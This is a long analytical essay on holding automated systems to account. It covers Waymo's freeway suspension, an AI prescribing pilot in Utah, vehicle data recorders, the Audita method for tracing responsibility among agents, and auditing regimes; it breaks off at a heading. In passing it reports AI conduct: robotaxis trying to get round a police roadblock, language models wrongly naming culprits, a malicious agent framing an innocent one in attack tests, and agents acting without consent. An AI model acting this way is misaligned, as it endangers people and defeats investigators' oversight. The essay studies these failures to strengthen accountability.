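California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 without needing a statistical trigger. According to Fortune, several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still operating on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

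This is close to what Bakirtzis and colleagues proposed, since the state withdrew approval for one context and left it in place for another. The state was right not to treat the company's good crash record as decisive. An 82% reduction in injury crashes is very little evidence that a car will respect a police roadblock, and one car that tries to drive round it is evidence of a serious fault even if it hits nobody. Restricting the cars also protects people while engineers look for a repair, which may take time. Of two safety recalls that Waymo had issued by the end of November, one still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

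Utah is moving towards less supervision. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

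The limits on what the AI can prescribe do more to keep patients safe than the number of cases reviewed. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 patients, they can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%. If they still find none after 500, they can say it is below about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. Doctors would then have to catch it in the weekly sample, and if they checked 20 patients a week, they would come across such an error about once a year.

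That may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be reckless for chemotherapy. Becker's describes the stages as depending on the number of patients. A stronger scheme would also require the error rate to be below a set limit before each relaxation of review, and restore full review after a major software update. Otherwise doctors might closely supervise the first version of the software and barely check a very different later one.

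Reviewing prescriptions can also miss what a consultation would reveal. A doctor talking to a teenager about acne might notice that the patient is deeply depressed about it. Another doctor, checking the prescription a week later, would see only a suitable cream at a suitable dose.

### Faults that cause no crash

The freeway incidents came to light even though nobody was hurt, but they were unusually easy to detect because police officers were there and the cars were plainly doing something forbidden. In San Francisco, too, the emergency services reported the robotaxis that got in their way. Cyclists who have to brake because a van cuts in have no such channel for reporting it, and most will ride on without telling anyone.

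The UN rules could cover some faults of this kind. Their list of reportable occurrences includes failures to meet the rules' own driving requirements, one of which is to comply with traffic law. The draft gave "collision" as an example of such a failure, and a 2026 proposal summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, would delete that example. Deleting it would help if it discouraged manufacturers from assuming that the category covers only crashes. The category still wouldn't cover conduct that is legal but inconsiderate, such as always making pedestrians wait when the law is unclear about who goes first.

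Companies can usually collect enough data to review how a system behaves. If each of the ten thousand vans passes ten cyclists a day, the company can record 100,000 passing distances daily. An update that reduced the average gap from 1.5 metres to 1.4 would be obvious by the next morning, years before it showed up in the injury figures. The company could also measure how long pedestrians wait at crossings, or compare how the vans behave in rich and poor districts. But someone has to decide that these things are worth measuring, and a company has little reason to publish an unflattering figure that nobody asked for. An authority could make such measurements a condition of approval, and cyclists' and pedestrians' groups could help to choose them.

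This kind of measurement might have given warning of the swerve in which the motorcyclist lost a leg. Other vans had presumably crossed solid lines to avoid cyclists many times before, and by luck had met no oncoming traffic. A monitoring system that counts only crashes would have treated each crossing as a success. Counting the crossings would at least have revealed the pattern, though the authority would also have needed to know whether each van had checked the opposite lane before it moved.

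## What records show why a system chose as it did?

Investigators of the motorcyclist's injury need to know why the van swerved. Counting how often the vans crossed solid lines would have revealed a pattern, but not the reason for it. The van would have followed the same path whether it had failed to detect the motorcycle, expected it to turn off, or predicted the collision and still rated the swerve as the best option. If a sensor missed the motorcycle, an engineer has to repair the sensor, and its supplier may be to blame. If the van predicted the collision and swerved anyway, it acted as it was trained to, and every other van in the fleet will do the same. Fisher and colleagues made the same point with their two speeding cars.

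Investigators can ask a human driver why they acted as they did, and even a mistaken or self-serving answer gives them somewhere to start. Without a driver, the driving system could be the only source of first-hand evidence about a collision, according to SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021). What investigators can learn from the system depends on what its makers chose in advance to record.

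### What a crash recorder keeps

Many cars already carry an event data recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) compares it with an aircraft's flight recorder, which keeps the latest 17 to 25 hours of data, whereas a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. Chen and Hynd (2025) explain in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that these recorders typically store data only when an impact is severe enough to set off the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not be that severe, so the records are least likely to cover the people most exposed to a vehicle's choices.

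The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require a different device, a data storage system for automated driving. Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on what the device should record, say it logs the time of events such as the software taking control, asking a person to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre, or detecting a collision or a serious fault. They say a triggering event, such as a collision, also starts a more detailed recording of how the vehicle behaved.

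The detailed recording includes images. In April 2026, experts proposed requiring images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to UNECE. In June, the World Forum adopted an amended text that included changes to the data-recording rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 94 metres in seven seconds. In the van's case, the images should show the cyclist wobbling and the motorcycle approaching. The experts had also agreed in February on definitions for "detected objects", GlobalAutoRegs reports. If the van had logged the motorcycle as a detected object, investigators could rule out a failure to detect it.

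They still wouldn't know why the van swerved, because none of the data that Chen and Hynd describe would show which other manoeuvres the software had compared, or how much weight it gave to the line, the cyclist and the motorcycle. This partly reflects the device's purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party agreed while drafting the requirements that the main aims were to monitor safety and to identify when the software was in control, and that settling liability was a possible use but not the primary goal. Knowing who was in control is very useful when a person on board might have been driving, but nobody was aboard the van, so control was never in doubt.

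The device may also fail to record near misses that would have given warning. In March 2026 the experts were still clarifying what counts as a near miss and whether recording them would improve safety. Until they settle this, a van that crosses a solid line and encounters nobody may leave no detailed record. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns on behalf of car suppliers that excessive data requirements could raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. Keeping images of every near miss across a large fleet would cost much more than keeping fourteen seconds of images around a rare collision, which seems a modest demand.

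### Recording the reasoning

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box", which would record the robot's internal states as well as its movements. Charisi and colleagues adopted the idea for robots with an ethical governor, a program that vetoes unacceptable plans. The box would record the governor's reasoning in the moments before an accident, so that an investigator could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision".

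This would work well for the emergency-landing aircraft that Dennis and Fisher describe, whose log could list the landing sites the software believed were available and the principles each would violate. If the log showed a crowded field as empty, investigators would look at the sensors, but if the list was right and the ranking was wrong, they would look at whoever approved the ranking. The van has no such ranking to log, and an investigator could have a complete record of its internal states and still be unable to interpret them.

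*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for black boxes in robots that interact with people. It covers sensor data, motor commands and control decisions, and is meant for near misses as well as accidents. Charisi and colleagues had left open what the box should record, how often, over what period, and how to protect the privacy of people in the data.

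The box is only one source of evidence. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which a volunteer wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then used their accounts and the box's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. This seems the right way to use a log, since the log can't show what the wearer expected the machine to do.

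IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5, with separate scales for users, the wider public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Buyers and regulators can use it to specify what a recorder or an explanation must achieve. For users, a system reaches level 3 if it can explain its latest action on request, and level 4 if it can also explain what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Separate scales make sense because an investigator can use raw data that would baffle a passenger. But a van could score highly for investigators while offering almost nothing to the motorcyclist, who counts as a member of the public.

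Du and Chen (2026) write in *Audita* that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events so that people can trace and audit how they operated. Legislators have postponed this obligation, which Du and Chen describe as already in force, along with the duty of human oversight. Neither duty would have covered the van. Du and Chen mainly object that the act requires records without ensuring that anyone can rely on them. An ordinary log may show that a hiring system rejected a candidate at 10:42, but it doesn't establish who wrote the entry, whether someone changed it later, or whether other entries are missing. A company facing a large claim has good reason to dispute such a log.

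### Tracing a harm back through its commands

Du and Chen designed Audita to keep a record that would hold up in such a dispute. It is meant for groups of machines and programs that send one another commands, such as the software planners, robot arms and automatic carts in a warehouse. It combines a secure record with a method for working out who caused a harm.

Each command names its author, cites the earlier messages that prompted it, and states its intended effect. The author signs it with a secret digital key. The system rejects commands without citations and logs a receipt for every delivery. An author who cites a message admits to having acted on it, so investigators don't have to guess the connection from the timing.

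At regular intervals, the recorder calculates a fingerprint from all the new messages, links it to the previous fingerprint and publishes it. Changing even one message would produce a different fingerprint. The machine's vendor, the software supplier, the factory's operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold a copy, so any of them can check the record and none can secretly rewrite it. A forged message fails the checks. Someone can still delete a message, but the fingerprint and any messages that cite the deleted one will reveal the gap.

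After an accident, the operator defines the harm as something the data can show, such as a robot arm coming closer to a worker than the safety limit allows. The program then follows the citations backwards from the harm and collects the commands that led to it. It applies two tests:

1. Did the command's intended effect actually happen and contribute to the harm? If a safety lock blocked the command, the program removes it from the list of causes.
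2. Would the harm have happened without the command? The program works this out on a simplified model, then checks the answer by running the real software again from the recorded state with the command removed. It reports a cause only if the rerun confirms it.

To grade each cause, Du and Chen use a formula based on earlier work by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

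X is a set of commands whose removal would have averted the harm, with no unnecessary commands included. W, the witness set, contains any other facts that the test must hold as they actually were for the removal to avert the harm. The bars mean the number of items in each set. If an agent's commands appear in several such sets, its degree is the highest of the results. In Du and Chen's scenarios, removing a command never makes the harm more likely, so W is empty and the degree is 1/|X|.

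### Two start orders and a missing stop order

Suppose a planning program and a scheduling program each order a robot arm to start while a worker is within its reach, and either order is enough to start it. Removing either order alone makes no difference, because the other still starts the arm. A method that removes one order at a time would therefore find neither program responsible. Removing both orders would have kept the worker safe, so X contains two orders, and each program's degree of responsibility is 1 / (2 + 0) = 1/2.

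These degrees measure how close each agent came to being decisive, not its share of the blame, so an insurer couldn't simply use them to split the bill. If the arm had needed both orders to start, removing either one would have averted the accident. Each order would then be a cause by itself, with a degree of 1, and the two degrees would add up to 2.

Suppose the worker enters the cell to repair the arm. A supervising program should send a stop order first but never does, and another program starts the arm in the normal way. An ordinary log would contain the start order and nothing from the supervisor. Audita can treat the missing order as an event because the supervisor's duty to send it is on a register. In the rerun, with the stop order added, the arm stays still and the worker is unhurt. X contains only the missing order, so the supervisor's degree is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1.

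Removing the start order would also have kept the worker safe, so the program that sent it is a cause too. Audita reports its findings under the four headings of negligence law (duty, breach, causation and harm) and finds an agent culpable only if it broke a duty and helped to cause the harm. The supervisor did both, but the program broke no duty. If a safety lock blocks an agent's forbidden command, the agent has broken a duty but has not caused the harm, so it is not culpable either.

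### How the method performed

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school maths problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers deliberately introduced faults and ran three sets of 480 problems. They also built CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated accidents with structures based on 42 public records of robot accidents.

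Audita was compared with a language model that reads the log and names a culprit, a method that removes one step at a time, and Shapley values, which average the difference an agent makes across every possible combination of agents. The error is the total difference between the degrees a method reports and the correct ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Error on maths failures | Average error on simulated accidents |
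|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without its register of duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita, able to consult the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that was not given the correct answers did slightly better on the maths failures, with an error of 0.159. It judged agents only by whether they had followed their duties, so it did not blame a solver that made a mistake while following them.

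The correct degrees come from the same theory of causes and duties that Audita applies, so its perfect score of zero shows that the program carries out the theory accurately in these cases, not that the theory matches what people mean by responsibility. Audita also did worse than Shapley values on the smallest of the three language models tested, with an error of 0.111 against 0.041.

The results for language models are more worrying. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita identified no one as responsible. The language models named someone every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, the only breach was a supervisor's failure to issue a stop order. Unless the researchers listed the supervisor as a suspect, the models named an innocent party in 67% to 100% of these cases. A company that uses a chatbot to analyze its logs after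 an accident will probably get the name of a culprit even if no one was at fault.

A solver and the aggregator shared responsibility for 138 of the 145 maths failures. This is partly because the design gave the aggregator a duty that, if carried out, would have caught most of the solvers' errors. But real organisations also employ checkers, and an investigation that looks only at the person who made the mistake will overlook them.

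When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the method assigned blame to an innocent agent in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed version. Deleting entries made the method's answers less precise, so it might report a range for the degree, such as 1/2 to 1, but the range contained the correct value in all 450 trials.

### What has to be true for it to work

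Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions. Investigators must be able to rerun the software exactly, with the same model weights, settings and random numbers. All influence between agents must pass through the recorded channel. And the signing keys must not be stolen, although the guarantees hold however badly the people and programs that legitimately have the keys behave.

Audita needs exact reruns, which rules out many current systems. If an agent relies on a language model that another company hosts, the same input may produce different outputs, and Audita can offer only statistical support for its conclusions. Without any rerun, it loses its advantage over language models. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models. So a company that keeps only ordinary logs, as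 the AI Act might allow, can't expect to later get the results from them that Audita achieves with reruns.

Driverless vehicles are harder to investigate because events on a street can't be rerun. Investigators could restore the van's software and feed it the same sensor data, but to find out what would have happened without the swerve, they would need to simulate how the cyclist and the motorcyclist would have moved. The reliability of their answer would depend on the simulation. Du and Chen's evidence also comes entirely from simulations, and they have not yet tried Audita on physical robots.

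Agents can also influence one another outside the record, as when a manager tells a technician in the corridor to ignore an alarm. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not assign any wrongly.

The calculation time also roughly doubled with each possible cause added, from just under a second with eight causes to about a minute with fourteen. If that continued, twenty causes would take over an hour and thirty would take about 47 days. Such a wait may be tolerable after a serious injury, but an operator couldn't run the calculation for every near miss.

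### Does being a cause amount to blame?

Du and Chen intend their results to inform human and legal judgment, not replace it. Their attack experiments give a good reason for this. A malicious program can wait for an innocent agent to send a routine message, then issue a harmful command and cite that message. The harm would not have happened without the message, so the innocent agent is a cause of it. In 600 simulated incidents, these attacks raised the innocent agent's degree to 1 every time. Audita identified the attacker and never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had broken no duty. People also distinguish between causing harm and being to blame for it. If someone has sworn to burn down an office on the day a colleague returns to work, the colleague's return is a cause of the fire, but nobody would blame the colleague.

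The moral judgment therefore depends mostly on the register of duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In the van's case, the swerve would comply if the register required the steering software to protect anyone directly in the van's path, but it would be a breach if the register allowed the van to cross a solid line only when the opposite lane is clear. Fisher and colleagues found that almost nobody had written down the operator's moral duties, and Audita can't identify a breach of a duty that isn't on the register.

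Even a complete register would leave some harm without a culprit. Du and Chen prove that if an agent can follow every duty and still make a mistake, no standard based only on the record can clear all such agents and also catch every harmful error. Audita would report such an agent as involved but not culpable, which usefully documents the culpability gap but does not close it.

The formula also leaves out the knowledge and control that moral responsibility usually requires. Many of the agents it grades are programs, which can't deserve blame, so someone has to trace the signature back to a company and ask what its staff knew. The people who matter most may be the engineers who chose the van's training data and the manager who approved its release. They made their decisions long before the accident, and a record of messages between machines would normally omit them. Investigators would also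 need the company's record of who approved each version of the software, what evidence they relied on, and what objections anyone raised.

Audita also leaves out harm that builds up gradually, because it can only examine events in which something goes wrong at a particular moment. It could be used to examine a van hitting a cyclist, but not the harm done by a fleet that makes cycling slightly more frightening every day.

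### Who should hold the records?

The manufacturer is the obvious keeper of these records because its vehicles produce the data and its engineers understand them, but it also has the most to lose from them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, reports that the recorder must resist unauthorised access and manipulation, and that the data must be retrievable electronically in standard formats. The manufacturer must also supply the information needed to interpret them. These requirements prevent the crudest abuses, but investigators still depend on the company to explain its data. In May 2026, the UN group was still preparing guidance on access, including what "readily accessible" means.

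A regulator that received all the data might use it for much more than investigating accidents. Images from thousands of vans would show where people walk, whom they meet and which clinics they enter. Storing the data securely would also be expensive.

Audita's published fingerprints suggest a compromise. The manufacturer could keep the data and immediately send the authority and the insurer the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about anyone in the street. After a serious accident, an independent investigator would have the right to the full record and could check it against the fingerprint. If data were missing, the investigator would know that the company had once held them. Whether a court should then assume that the missing data would have counted against the company is a legal question.

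The fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the data since the recorder sealed them. The manufacturer may have chosen not to record something important, so before approving the vehicle, the authority has to specify what it must record. For the vans, it could require a list of the manoeuvres that the software compared in any emergency, with the risk it predicted for each person nearby. Some learned systems don't produce such a list, and an authority might reasonably refuse to approve them for busy streets until they do.

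The manufacturer should also have to archive every version of the software it releases. A fleet that updates its software every month will have replaced the version involved in an accident long before most investigations finish. Without the old version, nobody can rerun the van's decision to find out what would have changed it.

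## Who audits these systems, and who checks the auditors?

Archived software and sealed records will help explain the motorcyclist's injury only if someone outside the company examines them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards, laws or ethical guidelines set in advance. An auditor could examine the van, the company that built it or the collision, and each audit would reveal something different about the swerve.

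### Auditing a product, a company or a crash

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways of auditing a product. A code audit reviews the source code. An auditor would have found little this way in the van, because no engineer wrote a rule about crossing the line. A functionality audit examines the reasons behind the system's decisions. The van's maker could not have fully explained how the van weighs a painted line against a rider, and an auditor could have reported that as a serious finding. An impact audit measures the system's effects, for example by counting how often the vans cross solid lines and recording who is nearby when they do.

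An audit of the company would look at who makes decisions, who approves releases and what training they have. It probably wouldn't uncover the swerve itself, but it might reveal that nobody at the company had the job of deciding when a van may cross a line. That gap could lead to other bad choices.

An incident investigation is the most likely to find the bad choice, since it starts from one, but by then the motorcyclist has lost a leg. A product audit that tests how the van behaves has the best chance of finding it earlier, if the auditor thinks to test a cyclist and an oncoming motorcycle together.

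Outsiders can sometimes audit a product without the maker's help. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They couldn't see its formula, so they compared the scores of people arrested in one Florida county with what those people did over the next two years. They found a disparity that a review of the company's documents would probably have missed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants.

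### Ethics-based auditing in eight steps

Ethics-based auditing checks whether the past or present behaviour of a person, organisation or system is consistent with stated moral principles. Unlike certification, it need not involve an outside body or end in an official document. According to Mökander and colleagues, existing schemes have converged on a procedure that the Information Accountability Foundation summarised in eight steps. Applied to the vans, they would be:

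1. Describe the system's purpose, which is to deliver parcels without a driver.
2. Define the standards it has to meet, for example that it must not expose motorcyclists to disproportionate risk.
3. Disclose what data it uses and which companies are involved.
4. Assess its effects on individuals, communities and their surroundings.
5. Judge whether the benefits justify the risks that remain.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent it is.
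7. Document the results and the reasoning.
8. Repeat the review periodically and use the findings to improve the system.

Choosing the standards and weighing benefits against risks are moral judgments, and the audit procedure doesn't tell anyone how to make them. Mökander and colleagues accept this, and designed ethics-based auditing to work with any coherent and justifiable set of principles, including one the company wrote itself. They expect the process to expose the values built into a system and make people argue about them. They also want audits to continue throughout a system's life and lead to redesign.

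### An audit that tested no software

The drug company AstraZeneca let Mökander and Floridi observe one of these audits. For their 2022 paper, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, they followed the company for 12 months and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca's board had published principles in 2020, including fairness, explainability and human oversight. In late 2021 the company hired a professional services firm to check how well its staff were applying them. The audit did not test any AI models. It lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of work, roughly a full-time year for one person.

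The auditors interviewed managers and read documents. One employee was surprised that the auditors asked only about basic assumptions and paperwork, and could not see what these questions had to do with AI.

Most of the difficulties were ordinary management problems. Staff disagreed about which systems the principles covered, and one manager insisted that the team did no AI, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company settled on a list of examples. The principles did not cover a statistical test that an analyst runs, but they did cover an automated one that sorts patients into groups for a clinical trial. The company still had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose which projects they examined in depth. This is a serious weakness, because a manager could avoid suggesting a troublesome project.

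The auditors also asked how suppliers had trained the systems that AstraZeneca bought. An employee replied that the company had tried and failed to get the data for one system. If the van's maker had bought its steering software from another firm, an auditor who asked about the swerve might have received the same answer.

The audit did some good because managers, knowing the auditors were coming, talked to their teams about the principles. The most productive discussions were about how to measure things like fairness. But Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system behaved better afterwards. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. Mökander and Floridi nonetheless conclude that this kind of audit, which lacks technical tests, cannot verify claims about what a self-learning system will do to people over time.

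### Four ways of choosing the examiner

The UN's driving rules combine an audit of the company with a review of its safety case. Inside Global Tech reports that a national approval authority does the review under Regulation No. 185, while countries that adopt the global technical regulation may use a designated assessor. Under the European Commission's existing rules for driverless vehicles, authorities can also rely on technical services. These are often private testing companies, and the manufacturer normally pays their fees.

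The authority's audit covers the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which it controls risk. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, auditors would verify, among other things, that the safety policy sets out principles, assigns responsibilities and engages staff in a culture of safety. One proposal would delete a sentence about actively developing competence through training and focus on whether training plans exist. Auditors can quickly check that a plan exists, but the original wording is closer to a check on whether staff have learned anything. The authority also checks whether the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and it could use this check to ask about solid lines.

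Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 will recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could take its vehicle to the most lenient authority and then sell it in many markets. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed harmonising the audits of safety management systems and having countries recognise one another's audit certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If countries recognised the certificates without harmonising the audits, manufacturers would have even more reason to choose the most lenient authority.

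The EU's AI Act relies much more on self-assessment. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, developers check their own documents and quality systems and declare that they comply. The main exception is biometric systems, whose developers need an outside examiner, called a notified body, unless they have followed agreed European standards. When AI is part of a medical device, the notified body that already examines the device also examines the AI.

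These checks become compulsory in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the same postponed dates as for human oversight. They won't apply to the vans. The Commission doesn't have to take the act's procedure for checking compliance into account in new vehicle rules, so vehicles will keep their own examiners.

US law lets the FAA delegate approval work to an aircraft manufacturer's own employees, who examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA gains experts it would struggle to hire, and people close to a design may notice problems that outsiders would miss. But these employees also answer to managers with deadlines. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegated staff, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a 2020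 report by a US House committee that investigated the 737 MAX.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary appoints statutory inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. They can enter premises and demand information. Because their purpose is to reduce future risk rather than to assign blame, people should be more candid with them. An engineer might tell an inspector that the team never discussed solid lines, even if the company's lawyers would not want that said in court. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, the act still needs secondary legislation and guidance before the wider system can operate.

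| Arrangement | Who checks | Who pays them | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules | An approval authority or assessor, sometimes with a testing company | The state, or the manufacturer through fees | The safety management system and safety case |
| EU AI Act, most listed uses | The developer | The developer | Its own documents and quality system |
| US aircraft approval | The manufacturer's staff, under FAA supervision | The manufacturer | Designs and test results |
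| British incident inspectors | Inspectors whom the minister appoints | The state | Individual incidents |

Boeing's delegated staff could examine a design early and knew it well, but they depended on the company. The British inspectors will be independent of the manufacturer but will usually start work after something has gone wrong. The minister who appoints them will also have approved the vehicles they investigate, though Britain's air accident investigators already work within that minister's department.

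### Autonomy certificates for software agents

Software agents have no equivalent of vehicle type approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that an outside body certify how much an agent does without its user. Their scale has five levels, which describe the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user asks |
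| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user |
| 3 | Consultant | Does the work, but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything; the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

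To get a certificate, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but is meant to show that the agent acts at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would apply only to one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The developer would have to apply again if it gave the agent a new tool for editing a database, for example, although the body could approve a minor change more quickly.

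The paper also sketches a test in which an agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with progressively more help from a user, until it reaches a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and an agent that books hospital appointments completes 70% of its tasks alone, 84% when a user can approve or reject its actions, and 93% when it can also ask for advice. The test would place it at level 3.

This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, but the certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without asking. An agent that booked operations without consulting anyone, and often got them wrong, might need a lot of help to reach 90%. It could then receive a low autonomy level even though nothing stopped it from acting alone. A certifier would learn more by counting how often the agent went ahead when it should have asked.

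The certificate would also tell a hospital little about who makes the moral judgments. Feng and colleagues count other AI agents as users, so a level 3 agent might consult only another program. Even with a human user, a level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and they accept that this may be difficult. If the appointments agent overlooked the line about missing consent, it would have no reason to ask for approval. The certificate would still help the hospital know when its staff had to be available, as long as nobody took it as evidence of good judgment.

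### When the company pays its auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one. The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors tended to record readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

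Regulators could use the same method for the testing companies that examine vehicles. It should work well for braking distances, which a second team can measure again, but less well for judgments about whether a swerve was reasonable.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve the company employees who do delegated certification work, and banned their supervisors from interfering with it. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit of these employees in a way that reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

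Mökander and colleagues suggest revoking the licences of both the auditor and the company when a system fails. That would give auditors a strong reason to be careful, but an equally strong reason to deny that a system had failed, so someone else would have to investigate.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, distinguish seven levels of access for auditors. At the lowest level, an auditor sees only the development process and works from checklists. At higher levels, the auditor can try made-up inputs, then use the real training data, and later change the model's settings and retrain it. At the highest, the auditor sees everything the developers see. Akula and Garibay think full access best suits internal auditors or in-house consultants, which would give the most access to the auditors who depend most on the company.

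An auditor might have found the van's swerve with fairly modest access. They could have run the driving software in a simulator, without seeing how it worked inside, and tested how it responded to a wobbling cyclist and an oncoming motorcycle on a two-lane street.

Companies can cheat on tests they can recognise. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during official tests, and the cars passed until researchers measured them on ordinary roads. The EU later tightened oversight of the authorities that approve vehicles. Since September 2020, their counterparts in other countries have been able to review them, and the Commission has been able to test vehicles itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. For the vans, the equivalent would be unannounced tests in situations the manufacturer had not seen.

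Mökander and colleagues propose giving outside auditors privileged access under secure conditions to protect trade secrets and personal data. They noted in 2021 that most schemes did not yet protect users' data from the auditors.

Even complete access may not reveal why a system makes a moral choice. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined a small language model as it processed moral dilemmas, using short descriptions of what its internal units respond to. Only about 5% of the units that the researchers retained had descriptions related to ethics. But a good judgment about a medical dilemma should draw heavily on medical knowledge, and a unit can carry morally relevant information whatever its label, so the paper rejects the inference that ethics played little part in the model's answers.

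### Auditing without an agreed standard

ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS judged the software by different definitions of fairness. The company replied to ProPublica that people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both sides had described the software correctly, so an auditor would have to choose a definition before passing or failing it.

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) adds that ethics-based audits usually have no specific benchmarks, and that it is unclear even in principle what would prove that a system embodies a value. Suppose the van company's principle is to protect vulnerable road users. The swerve protected a cyclist and injured a motorcyclist, so the company could cite the principle in its defence and the motorcyclist could cite it in a complaint.

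Mökander and colleagues want the auditor to make such trade-offs visible and involve the people affected, so that the outcome is at least publicly defensible. AstraZeneca's auditors did part of this by asking open questions instead of using a checklist. Staff found the discussions useful, but nobody has shown that the discussions changed a decision. An ethics assurance argument could provide a firmer standard, because cyclists and motorcyclists would help agree on it in advance. An auditor could then check whether the company had kept to the agreement, which is much easier than deciding what the company should have agreed to.

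### Passing the audit and passing the blame

After a collision, a manufacturer can say that its van passed an audit, and the auditor can reply that it only checked the documents. Mökander and colleagues try to prevent this by separating the two roles. The organisation that builds or uses a system remains responsible for making it ethically sound, and the auditor is responsible only for verifying the organisation's claims and supporting records. This is the right division, but a company has little reason to respect it if the audit report stays private.

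Publishing an audit's results can pressure a company to improve its system. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' face-analysis software, which misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the original audit had not covered misclassified 22.5% and 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

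The companies might have improved their software anyway, so this doesn't prove that publication caused the whole improvement. But the contrast with the other two is striking, and the findings were specific enough for engineers to act on. AstraZeneca's audit examined procedures and was meant for internal decision-makers. An authority could require van companies to publish what their auditors found about passing distances or line crossings, and what the companies changed as a result.

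### New verification bodies

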